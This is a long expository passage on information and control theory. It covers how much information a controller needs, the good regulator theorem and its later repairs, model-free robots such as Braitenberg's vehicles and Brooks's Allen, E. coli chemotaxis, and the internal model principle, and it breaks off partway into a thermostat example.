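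Sometimes no rule for using an observation does better than ignoring it. Suppose a lamp has a push switch that toggles it on and off. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, pressing the switch blindly removes no entropy, while a reliable light sensor supplies 1 bit of information and lets the agent remove 1 bit of entropy. But suppose the lamp is on 90% of the time and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. After an "on" reading, the lamp is about 99% likely to be on, and after an "off" reading, the chances are even. An agent that wants the lamp off should therefore press the switch after an "on" reading, and can do either after an "off" reading. The lamp ends up off 90% of the time, the same as if the agent had always pressed the switch, even though the reading carries about 0.21 bits of information about the lamp.

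### Fifty bits that control a million

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation an agent can gain from one bit of observation. He measured optimisation by giving the agent a random goal and working out how much the outcome would reveal about that goal. For example, an agent that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes on request has 10 bits of optimisation. He conjectured that each bit of observation adds at most one bit of optimisation.

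An observation can add many more bits of control than it contains. Suppose an environment displays any million-bit message the agent chooses if the agent also enters the correct 50-bit password, and displays zeros otherwise. An agent that hasn't seen the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. Once it has seen the password, it controls a million bits, so observing 50 bits has added almost a million bits of control.

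The Touchette–Lloyd theorem still holds in this example. Suppose a similar lock protects a store of a million random bits, which stay as they are unless someone enters the password and overwrites them. An agent that has seen the password can set them all to zero, which removes a million bits of entropy with 50 bits of information. A blind agent could do the same if the password were always the same string. B has to cover that starting distribution too, so it is a million bits, and the limit is 1,000,050 bits.

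The theorem is true here but nearly useless. An observer who saw a million bits of entropy disappear could subtract B and conclude only that the agent had at least zero bits of information. The same problem arises in any environment where one action turns every state into the same state, such as 00000. A blind agent can then remove all the entropy, so no result would be evidence that the agent had observed anything.

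*Do-Divergence*, a post on the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment about sorting gas molecules, gives a bound that avoids this problem. It keeps the starting distribution fixed and compares the agent with a blind copy, which takes the same actions equally often but without regard to what the agent observes. Let P(y) be the probability of outcome y for the agent, and Q(y) its probability for the blind copy. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

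D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y)),

measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the theorem is that it can't exceed the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. With the locked store, the agent always produces a million zeros, while its blind copy enters passwords at random and succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The divergence is log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits, which is exactly the information the agent used.

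This bound measures how much observation changed the outcome, and the change may be for the worse. A thermostat wired backwards would score as highly as one wired correctly if each heated the room half the time. The blind copy may also be a poor baseline, since another blind agent might do much better.

### From low entropy to a goal

An agent can achieve low entropy and still fail at its goal. If an agent wants the lamp off but trusts a sensor that is always wrong, it will press the switch whenever the lamp is off and leave it alone whenever the lamp is on. The lamp will always end up on, yet by the theorem's measure this agent does as well as one with a perfect sensor.

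Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged in 2000 that control requires more than limiting entropy, though they called the ability to limit it a prerequisite. But how much a controller must limit entropy, if at all, depends on its goal. A card-shuffling machine is meant to make the order of the cards as uncertain as possible, and a thermostat that may let the room vary between 19 and 21 °C doesn't need to narrow that range.

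Wentworth showed how entropy fits into the more general aim of maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Give each outcome y a target probability M(y) proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility u(y). If P is the distribution of outcomes that the agent actually produces, then

expected utility = log₂ Z − [H(Y) + D(P‖M)],

where Z is the sum of 2 to the power u(y) over all outcomes. The agent can't change Z, so it maximises expected utility by minimising the sum in the brackets. The first term is the entropy of the outcome, and the second is the outcome's divergence from the target distribution.

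For example, suppose a comfortable room has a utility of 3 and a cold or hot one has a utility of 0. The target probabilities are then 0.8 for comfortable and 0.1 each for cold and hot.

| What the controller produces | Entropy | Divergence from target | Sum | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comfortable | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Comfortable 80%, cold 10%, hot 10% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.4 |
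| Each a third of the time | 1.58 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Always hot | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

The controller that always overheats the room has the same entropy as the perfect one but does worse than leaving the temperature to chance. The controller that matches the target distribution exactly is also suboptimal, because the remaining entropy lowers its utility.

The obvious way to restate the Touchette–Lloyd theorem in terms of utility does not work, because the inequality then holds without any information term if B may again use any starting distribution. An agent's average gain in utility is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action. Some pair has the highest gain, and a blind agent achieves that gain if the environment always starts in that state and the agent always takes that action. No sighted agent can therefore beat B. *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility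 among its open questions.

Keeping the starting distribution fixed gives a usable result for a goal that an agent either reaches or misses. Suppose an agent reaches the goal with probability p, and the best blind agent facing the same starting distribution reaches it with a lower probability q. It follows from the bound in *Do-Divergence* that the agent's actions must carry at least

p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

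bits of information about what it observes. For a thermostat that should heat the room half the time, the best blind rule is right 50% of the time. A thermostat that is right 90% of the time therefore needs at least 0.53 bits per decision, which is exactly what the misfiring thermostat in the first section had. The requirement is much lower if the goal is easy. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time where a blind one would succeed 95% of the time might need only about 0.04 bits. (How much information an agent needs for a given level of reward is a separate calculation, which belongs with reward maximisation.)

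### More than one step

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers one observation followed by one action. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis from entropy to the wider class of convex cost functions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes analogous results for repeated actions, though these concern the physical entropy of physical systems.

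Repeating the one-step calculation at every moment would give misleading answers, because an agent's earlier actions affect the states it meets later. Suppose a timer runs a heater from six to seven every morning. The heater is off at both half past five and half past seven, but the room is warm only at the later time because the heater has run. The state of the timer and the temperature of the room therefore share information over the day, even though the timer has no sensor. To correct for this, Touchette and Lloyd treat past actions as known and count only the information that a new observation adds.

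An agent can take in a large amount of information over many steps even if it takes in very little at each one. In Maxwell's thought experiment, a demon sits by a door between two halves of a container and opens it only for molecules going one way. The bound in *Do-Divergence* implies that the demon's actions must carry at least n bits of information to gather n molecules on one side. The demon can collect those bits over time by watching the small area around the door, without any record of where the rest of the gas is.

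Other tasks, such as inferring an open window from repeated failures to warm a room, require a record. *Proof Explained* lists them as another open question, because the theorem assumes that the present state contains everything relevant. The post also calls for a result about knowledge of the environment's dynamics, which the theorem does not count. Even a player who sees all five bits of the string can use them reliably only by knowing, or having been built to exploit, the rule that a match produces 00000.

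## When a controller must store a model

A heating controller that infers an open window from two failures to warm a room has to store information between readings. The best-known claim about what a controller must store is the *good regulator theorem*. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that designers had treated model-making as optional and that the theorem made it compulsory. They also concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

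Conant and Ashby proved a much narrower result than their title suggests, but some writers still accept the claim as stated. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness but accepts that regulation requires an internal model. It describes a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby add probabilities to Ashby's table game. The environment is in some state S, the regulator takes an action A, and the two together determine the outcome Y. The regulator's policy, p(A|S), gives the probability of each action in each state. They first describe a goal as a set of good outcomes, such as a hunter's shot hitting a pheasant. For the proof, they instead define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome, H(Y), as low as possible.

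According to the theorem, the simplest regulators that reach this minimum always take the same action in a given state, so A = h(S) for some function h.

The proof rests mainly on a lemma that in any given state, all the actions a minimum-entropy regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome. The heater from Ashby's game shows why. If the six kinds of night are equally likely, its best rule produces 19 °C and 20 °C equally often, so the final temperature has 1 bit of entropy. Suppose a controller follows this rule except on nights that cool the room by three degrees, when it tosses a coin between the low setting (which gives 20 °C) and off (which gives 18 °C). The final temperature is then 19 °C with probability 1/2, 20 °C with probability 5/12 and 18 °C with probability 1/12, so the entropy rises to about 1.33 bits. If the controller always chose the low setting on those nights, the entropy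 would return to 1 bit.

The general argument works in the same way.

1. Suppose a regulator achieves the minimum entropy, but in some state s it sometimes takes action a₁, which leads to outcome y₁, and sometimes a₂, which leads to a different outcome y₂.
2. Compare how likely y₁ and y₂ are overall, counting all states. Call the more likely one y₁, or pick either if they are equal.
3. Change the policy so that in state s the regulator takes a₁ slightly more often and a₂ slightly less often. The probability of y₁ rises by exactly as much as that of y₂ falls.
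4. Making two probabilities more unequal in this way always lowers the entropy, just as a biased coin has less entropy than a fair one.
5. The new policy therefore has a lower entropy than the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

The lemma still allows one kind of randomness. In a room with two identical heaters, a controller that tosses a coin to choose between them regulates as well as one that always uses the left heater. Conant and Ashby regard the coin toss as unnecessary complexity. Without such tosses, the regulator's action is a function of the state, which proves the theorem. They acknowledge that regulators with needless randomness can be equally successful without being models in their sense, so "every" in their title is too strong even by their own account.

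### What counted as a model

Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of a system if its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". They looked for a definition with clearer limits but didn't find one. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is a model, but so is a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and perhaps a subway map that gets only the connections right. They conceded that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim like their title true, though they thought their own case was worth stating.

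A mapping can discard all information about the state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives the example of a golf green whose slopes carry the ball into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, such as 63 degrees. This angle counts as a model of where the hole is because a constant is a function of any variable, including the hole's position, but the angle and the position have zero mutual information.

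At the other extreme, a regulator could pass the state on unchanged. John Wentworth noted in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this identity function would also count as a model, however complicated the system. A wire from a thermometer to a valve would then be a model of the temperature. Wentworth thought the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. The mathematical physicist John Baez had earlier got stuck on its notation and unclear hypotheses, and guessed for himself what the theorem should be.

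Thobani also questions whether the regulator without randomness is the simplest one. An engineer might find a slightly noisy controller easier to build. In the theorem, "simplest" means only "without randomness" and does not describe how many parts a controller needs or how they are arranged.

### When the regulator cannot see the state

The proof lets the regulator choose an action separately for each state, so it assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly and doesn't have to infer it. With an imperfect sensor, the theorem's conclusion can be false. Even the best possible thermostat with a noisy sensor will sometimes heat a room at 20.5 °C and sometimes not, depending on the error in the reading. Its action is a function of the reading, but not of the temperature.

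Wentworth's first repair replaces the state with the belief state, the probabilities of the possible states given what the regulator has observed. He also changes the goal from minimizing entropy to maximizing expected utility. The expected utility of each action depends only on the belief state, so two observations that lead to the same belief state have the same best actions. Responding to them differently would add needless complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of its belief state.

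The argument is less direct for entropy, because the best action after one observation can depend on what the controller does after others. Suppose a controller could bring a room to exactly 19 °C or exactly 20 °C after either of two equally likely observations. Either choice leaves no uncertainty about the temperature after a given observation, but choosing 19 °C after one and 20 °C after the other gives the temperature 1 bit of entropy overall. Wentworth wasn't sure that his result would hold for entropy.

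Alfred Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that a regulator can minimise the entropy of outcomes by choosing one action for each belief state. Suppose a regulator randomises between two actions after some observation. Its distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two it would produce by always taking one action or always taking the other. A mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than at least one of them, so randomising is worse than always taking the better action, unless both actions give the same distribution, in which case randomising is unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to two observations with the same belief state, since responding to them differently is equivalent to randomising after a single observation. Harwood's proof allows the outcome to be partly random, and does not need the assumption, which Conant and Ashby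 made for convenience, that all minimum-entropy regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

Harwood stresses that these results are about behaviour, not internal structure. For example, a smoke alarm that sounds when smoke reaches a fixed density may behave exactly like a device that calculates the probability of a fire and sounds when it exceeds 5%. This doesn't mean that the alarm contains a probability. The equivalence holds even if the designer chose the density by trial and error.

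A commenter on Harwood's post also objects that ordinary thermostats fall outside the theorem, because they respond to the temperature they are regulating rather than to whatever disturbs it. Conant and Ashby had discussed this kind of regulation and considered it inferior, because the regulator can respond only after an error occurs. They contrasted it with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body produces more heat in advance. A regulator that acts on causes in this way can in principle remove all variation. But the cow's body has to produce about the right amount of heat before there is any error to correct it, so it must already embody some relation between cold skin and heat loss. The theorem does not settle whether that relation is a model, which depends on the definition.

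### Two rounds of information

Wentworth's second repair gives a condition under which a regulator must store something that better deserves to be called a model. The regulator first sees evidence X about the hidden state S, stores a summary M, and then loses access to X. Later it receives a message that determines which decision problem it faces. The theorem assumes this message is independent of X and S. The regulator chooses its action using only the message and M. Among the regulators with the highest possible expected utility, Wentworth considers those whose summary contains the least information.

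He assumes that the later problems are sufficiently varied. For any two different belief states that the evidence can produce, there must be at least one possible message for which the best actions differ. The result is that, for any two pieces of evidence x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

The summary is therefore equivalent to the belief state. It draws exactly the same distinctions, although it may encode them differently.

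To see why, suppose first that x and x′ lead to the same belief state. Then every action has the same expected utility after x as after x′, whatever message arrives, so the same actions are best. A summary that distinguished x from x′ would use memory without improving any decision, so it wouldn't contain the least information.

Now suppose that x and x′ lead to different belief states. By assumption, some message calls for different actions after each. If the summary were the same for both, the regulator would have no way to tell which evidence it had seen, and would respond to that message identically. It would be wrong in at least one case, so it wouldn't be optimal. The summaries must therefore differ. (For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that there is only one optimal policy, but he notes that the conclusion survives without this assumption.)

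His theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. Later information can select enough different problems that any two belief states call for different actions in at least one of them.

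### A window that may be open

Suppose a heating controller can't observe whether a storeroom window is open. Each evening it receives evidence that puts the probability that the window is open at either 0.6 or 0.9, equally often. During the night it can send a caretaker to check the window and shut it. A useful trip gains 1 unit. A needless trip loses 1 unit if the caretaker is on duty and 3 units if he is at home asleep. The controller learns whether the caretaker is on duty from a second message, which arrives after the evidence.

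| Probability that the window is open | Expected value of a trip, caretaker on duty | Expected value of a trip, caretaker at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Doing nothing is worth zero, so sending a caretaker is best when the probability exceeds 0.5 if the caretaker is on duty, or 0.75 if the caretaker is at home.

If the caretaker is always on duty, the controller should order a trip every night because both probabilities are above 0.5, so it needs no memory of the evidence. If the caretaker is sometimes at home, the controller needs 1 bit of memory to record which of the two probabilities it had, because they fall on opposite sides of 0.75.

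The controller doesn't have to contain the numbers 0.6 and 0.9. It could store 0 for 0.6 and 1 for 0.9. An engineer who knew the costs and could see how the controller used the bit could infer only that 0 stood for a probability between 0.5 and 0.75, and 1 for a higher one. To recover the exact probabilities, the engineer would also need to know what evidence the controller could receive.

Suppose the evidence could also give a probability of 0.8. This is on the same side of both thresholds as 0.9, so a controller with the least possible memory would treat the two alike, and its summary would no longer be equivalent to the belief state. It would have to distinguish them only if some later decision had a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. For a window that is either open or shut, forcing the controller to distinguish n different probabilities takes at least n − 1 thresholds, one between each neighbouring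 pair. Recording which probability applies then takes at most log₂ n bits on average.

The storage requirement grows quickly with the number of hidden facts. Ten windows can be open or shut in 1,024 combinations, so a full belief state consists of 1,023 independent probabilities. But if each later decision depends on only one window, ten separate probabilities are enough. The controller needs to store the fact that a strong wind tends to blow two windows open together only if some decision depends on both.

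*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes a similar point more generally. It treats these theorems as simple consequences of a statistical idea, the *minimal sufficient statistic*, which is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything the data reveal about a chosen quantity. The summary is the belief state if that quantity is the state, but it can be much smaller if the quantity is only the utility of the available actions. The post argues that this is why the theorems are consistent with *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the value of actions without learning a model of its environment.

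### Which systems meet the conditions

Real systems are seldom exactly optimal, and a small departure from optimality can remove the need to store anything. On nights when the caretaker is at home, a controller that remembers the evidence gains 0.3 units on average, because it orders a trip only at 0.9. Without the memory, it gains nothing on average, whether it always orders a trip or never does. But if the caretaker is at home only one night in a hundred, storing the bit adds only 0.003 units per night to a total of about 0.5. A controller with no memory would then achieve more than 99% of the best possible result, although an optimal one would still have to store the bit.

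Whether an agent needs to keep earlier information depends on what it can observe when it acts. If the controller could read a sensor on the window during the night, it could forget the evening's evidence. This supports Brooks's view that a machine can often use the world in place of a stored model. That approach works less well when the evidence was available only briefly or the agent can't observe the relevant part of the environment.

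The theorem's penalty on memory use only removes whatever the controller might store besides the belief state. Without that penalty, a controller could keep the evening's raw sensor readings and calculate the probability only when it needed it. If the other three conditions hold, any two different belief states must still leave different records in memory, because otherwise some decision would be worse. An inspector who found a large memory full of irrelevant detail therefore couldn't conclude that the belief state was missing, though it might be harder to find.

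Systems differ most in the variety of later problems they face. A thermostat with a fixed setting faces the same problem every time, so the theorem does not require it to store a belief state. A household robot that may be asked to find keys, water plants or let in a visitor has many more reasons to remember what it saw. Even so, its possible tasks are unlikely to separate *every* pair of belief states. The robot may need to remember nothing about the plants except whether each is dry.

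A reader's comment on Wentworth's post suggests that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments. The two rounds could correspond to training and use, with the training data as the earlier evidence, the network's weights as the summary, and each new input determining the problem. It seems plausible that networks tend to develop such models, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because training doesn't guarantee optimal decisions or necessarily minimise the information in the weights. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) raises a similar objection to applying Conant and Ashby's original theorem, arguing that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

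### Knowing the state without predicting its changes

Wentworth's theorem concerns knowledge of the environment's state. In the example, the stored bit records evidence about whether the window is open. The controller also depends on the caretaker shutting an open window, but that fact is built into its rule for when to order a trip. If a new caretaker opened shut windows instead of shutting open ones, the best decisions would change but the evidence and the stored bit could stay the same, so the bit does not show what a trip does.

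A modeller could count some facts about the effects of actions as part of the hidden state, such as whether the controller's boiler is weak or strong. If later decisions depended on the boiler's strength, the theorem would require the controller to remember any evidence about it. But the controller could use that memory to choose between two fixed heating schedules without being able to work out how warm the room would be under a third. Recovering the probabilities with which actions change the state requires further assumptions about the goals an agent can achieve.

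Thobani proposes a stricter definition, under which a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. A stored belief state can guide behaviour without predicting what will happen next.

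## Bacteria and robots without an evident model

Some agents reach their goals while storing almost no information about their surroundings. Simple robots and bacteria, the usual examples, can find a lamp, cross a cluttered room or move towards food by reacting to whatever they sense at the time. They can do without much of a model because they keep sensing new information about the goal and a single wrong move does them little harm.

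### A vehicle that finds a lamp

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of small machines with simple wiring. One has two light sensors at the front and two rear wheels, each with its own motor. In the dark, both motors run at full speed. The more light a sensor receives, the more it slows the motor on its own side. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel spins more slowly than the right and the vehicle turns left. Both motors slow as the vehicle approaches the lamp, and it stops facing the light.

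No part of the vehicle records where the lamp is. At every moment, the difference between the two sensors' readings indicates which way to turn, and turning that way reduces the difference. The vehicle will also follow a lamp that someone carries slowly around the room.

However, the vehicle responds to brightness and cannot measure distance. Light weakens with the square of the distance, so a vehicle that stops 50 centimetres from one lamp will stop one metre from a lamp four times as bright. If someone switches the lamp off, the vehicle speeds up and drives straight ahead, because it has kept no record of where the lamp was. If a glass partition is in the way, the vehicle will push against it indefinitely. Crossing the two wires would make the vehicle turn away from the light, so the person who connects them has to know which arrangement produces which turn. As with the thermostat, the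 vehicle succeeds partly because of what its designer knew.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks built real robots on similar lines. His 1986 paper *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* describes one called Allen, which sensed objects with a ring of sonar range finders. Allen's lowest layer treated every nearby object as if it were pushing the robot away, with closer objects pushing harder, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The next layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so. A third layer looked for distant open places and steered towards them. It overrode the random heading and tracked progress by measuring how far the wheels had turned. The lower layers kept running, so the robot could still avoid a person who stepped in front of it.

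Rodney Brooks's robot Allen could wander around laboratories and machine rooms without a floor plan. Brooks argued that a central model would have been a burden, because a robot that plans its route on a stored map has to notice every moved chair and correct the map. Allen simply detected the chair's new position in its next sonar reading. Each layer of its control system also needed only a small part of what the sensors could provide. To avoid a chair, Allen needed the chair's direction and distance but didn't need to recognize it as a chair.

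Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory that collected drink cans, even used its surroundings to coordinate its own parts. One behaviour drove the robot until a can was in front of its arm, but didn't send the arm a message. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted a light beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert would therefore carry it off as if it had found the can itself.

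These robots fail when they need information that their sensors can't detect. Allen could not go back to a particular room on request, since it had no record of where the room was. In a dead end, the robot could get stuck when the pull towards an open place beyond the wall balanced the push from the wall. Allen's third layer also used a small amount of memory to track the distance travelled, which is an estimate of the robot's position. In 1986 Brooks still intended to add layers that would build maps. His robots are strong evidence that moving about safely does not require a central model, but much weaker evidence that fetching a named object from another building can be done without one.

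Polani (2011) argues in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden* that an agent's surroundings can also reduce the information it needs. One of his test environments is a walled 11-by-11 grid in which an agent moves north, east, south or west. If the goal is the north-east corner, an agent that alternates between north and east will reach it from any square without sensing anything, because the walls stop it overshooting. The same routine reaches a goal in the centre from only a few squares, even though the centre is closer on average.

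### How E. coli climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food such as amino acids, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*. It alternates between *runs*, in which it swims roughly straight for about a second, and *tumbles*, which turn it in a random direction. The cell compares the present concentration of food with the recent concentration, and tends to delay its next tumble if the concentration has been rising. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, explains that the cell is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends reliably before random jostling by the surrounding water turns it.

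The cell keeps a good direction for longer than a bad one, but it never chooses a direction. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last on average 1.1 seconds up the gradient and 0.9 seconds down it. A run in each direction then brings it an average of 4 micrometres closer to the food in 2 seconds, so it approaches the food at 10% of its swimming speed.

A bacterium needs memory to compare the present concentration of an attractant with an earlier one. Its receptors carry small chemical tags called methyl groups, and *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) describes how the number of tags records past concentrations. Attractant acts on the receptors quickly, but the number of tags takes several seconds to adjust, so the receptors' activity briefly reflects the difference between the present concentration and the earlier one. This memory records recent conditions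 and contains no map of where the food is.

### A hundredth of a bit per second

In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information this comparison provides. They counted only the information that flows into a cell from the concentration changes it experiences. They could not use the mutual information between those changes and the cell's movements, because a cell creates the changes by swimming. Even if a cell ignored the attractant, its movements would share information with the changes, much as the timer in an earlier section shared information with the temperature of the room it heated.

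Their estimate combined three measurements.

1. They tracked swimming cells in a uniform solution to find how a cell's velocity varies over time. Multiplying velocity by the steepness of a gradient gives the concentration changes a cell would experience in that gradient.
2. They fixed 442 cells in place and repeatedly raised and lowered the attractant by 10%. Fluorescent labels on two proteins allowed them to follow the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors that makes tumbles more likely.
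3. They recorded the same activity in 262 cells at a constant concentration, which revealed how much it fluctuates by itself.

From these they calculated that CheA's activity acquires about 0.22 × g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient (the change in the natural logarithm of the concentration per millimetre). In the gradients they tested, the rate was about 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second. A cell would need about 1 bit per run to distinguish reliably between heading up and down the gradient.

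They also derived the greatest average speed at which a cell that runs and tumbles can climb with a given information rate I:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D).

Here v is the average speed up the gradient, v₀ is the speed during a run, and D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell. F ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how often the cell tumbles and how much each tumble turns it. It was about 0.53 for a typical cell. The square root means that four times as much information allows twice the average speed up the gradient.

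Finally, they filmed cells climbing real gradients and compared their speeds with this limit. The figures below follow from their fitted results.

| Rise in concentration per millimetre | Information rate (bits per second) | Climbing speed (share of run speed) | Greatest possible with that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.002 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 22% | 0.009 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 49% | 0.035 | 7.6% | 11.5% |

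The cells reached about 66% of the greatest speed their information allowed, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Even such poor information can be useful. A report on which of two equally likely directions a cell is facing carries about 0.01 bits if it is right 56% of the time. A walker who followed such reports would take 56 steps uphill for every 44 downhill, a net gain of 12 steps in every hundred. Reports that were right only 53% of the time would carry about a quarter as much information but still allow half the progress.

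The 66% is an estimate for a typical cell in a shallow gradient. Mattingly and colleagues measured the enzyme's responses in cells fixed in place, and climbing speeds in other cells of a closely related strain. Their limit applies only to cells that swim in this way, and a cell that tumbled less often could climb faster with the same information.

### Information that the cell loses

The molecules that reach a cell's surface contain far more information than the cell uses. Because they arrive at random, even a cell that counted every molecule could not tell exactly how fast the concentration was changing. This sets a physical limit on what any cell can learn. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* by comparing the information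 in CheA's activity with the information in the arriving molecules.

In very shallow gradients, *E. coli* cells captured about 1.4% of the available information at the best of the three concentrations tested, and less at the other two. In the steepest gradient considered, the share rose to about 10%, mainly because the available information grows more slowly once the signal is strong. Internal noise in the cell's signalling causes most of the loss. The journal version, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

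This is compatible with the 66% in the earlier study, because that figure describes how well the cells use the information that reaches CheA, while the new one describes how much reaches it. Since speed grows with the square root of information, a cell that captured ten times as much information could climb about three times as fast. In simulations, ideal cells that counted every molecule climbed much faster than ordinary ones.

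Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must identify the gradient's direction correctly within a single run. Mattingly and colleagues point out that progress adds up over many runs, so there is no threshold below which climbing fails. In their terms, Berg and Purcell's condition requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 5.3, but simulated cells still climbed at a ratio of 0.15.

They also dispute a study that put the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* within a factor of about six of the physical limit. That study assumed that a cell estimates the change in concentration separately every 0.1 seconds, but the signal persists for about 0.45 seconds. An ideal cell could average over the longer period, which would put the real bacterium about 90 times further from the limit.

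It isn't clear that *E. coli* would benefit from capturing more information. Endres cites earlier work in which chemotaxis varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels, and notes that the new study relies mainly on information theory rather than independent simulations of the cell's chemistry. More accurate signalling might also use too much energy, or interfere with other tasks such as staying near food once the cell has found it. Either way, a cell can make steady progress using a very small share of the information that reaches it.

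Most of what makes this possible is fixed in the cell's chemistry, including the rule that the cell keeps going when the concentration rises. In the 2021 experiments, *E. coli* swam towards a chemical that resembles the amino acid aspartate, even though they cannot digest it.

### The internal model principle

In one respect, *E. coli* does seem to contain a model, though a very small one. In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the *internal model principle* for linear systems with controllers that act on the error, the difference between the actual output and the target. If such a controller eventually removes the error completely for a whole class of disturbances, and still does so when the system differs slightly from what its designer assumed, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

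A room that loses heat through an open window shows why. Let x be the room's deviation from its target temperature, u the heating, and d a constant loss of 2 degrees per step:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) − d.

A controller that heats in proportion to the error, with u = −kx, stays on only if some error remains. The temperature settles at x = −d/(0.5 + k), which leaves the room 2 degrees too cold when k is 0.5. A larger k reduces the error, but once k reaches 1.5 the temperature oscillates without settling, so the steady error is always more than 1 degree.

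Now give the controller a stored quantity z that adds up past errors, and let it set the heating equal to z:

z(t+1) = z(t) − 0.25x(t).

While the room is too cold, z grows. It stops changing only when x is zero, and by then it equals 2, the heat the room is losing. If the loss rises to 3 degrees, z settles at 3. If the loss stays at 2 but the heater delivers only 80% of its rated output, z settles at 2.5, and the error still disappears. Engineers call this *integral feedback*.

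Once the error is zero, it no longer gives the controller any information, but the controller must keep supplying 2 degrees of heat, so it has to store that value internally. While the error stays at zero, z is constant, like the disturbance. If the heat loss rose and fell every day, the controller would instead need an internal oscillation with a period of 24 hours.

The same kind of loop operates in *E. coli*. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that bacterial adaptation results from integral feedback. Their 2000 analysis used a mathematical model of the receptor chemistry. When the attractant increases and then stays constant, CheA's activity drops but returns to its old level within several seconds. According to Hansen, Endres and Wingreen's *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (2008), this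 return relies on two enzymes, one that adds methyl groups to the receptors and one that removes them. The number of methyl groups corresponds to z, and it changes until the activity is back at its resting level, then holds steady.

The methyl groups therefore both cancel the effect of a constant background and preserve the record of past concentrations with which the cell compares the present one. But exact cancellation doesn't guarantee good navigation. In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note that it leaves open how other properties, such as the speed of adaptation, affect performance. If the methyl groups adjusted too quickly, the cell would lose its record before it could average out the noise; if too slowly, the record would mix several runs in different directions.

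The principle requires very little knowledge from a controller. The quantity z records only the size of the disturbance and relies on the single assumption that the disturbance stays constant. It contains no information about windows, heaters or the layout of the room.

The requirement also applies only if the error must be removed completely. If z lost 1% of its value at each step, it would no longer be a true copy of a constant disturbance, but the room would settle only 0.08 degrees below its target. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for them. If so, the principle can explain why integral feedback is useful to a cell without proving the cell must have it.

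### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues respond to the apparent counterexamples by changing what it means to have a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment. A regulator succeeds if, from a suitable starting state, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever.

A thermostat can illustrate the proof. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C or below, turns it off at 21 °C or above, and otherwise leaves the switch as it was. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19 °C, then repeats. The interpretation takes four steps.

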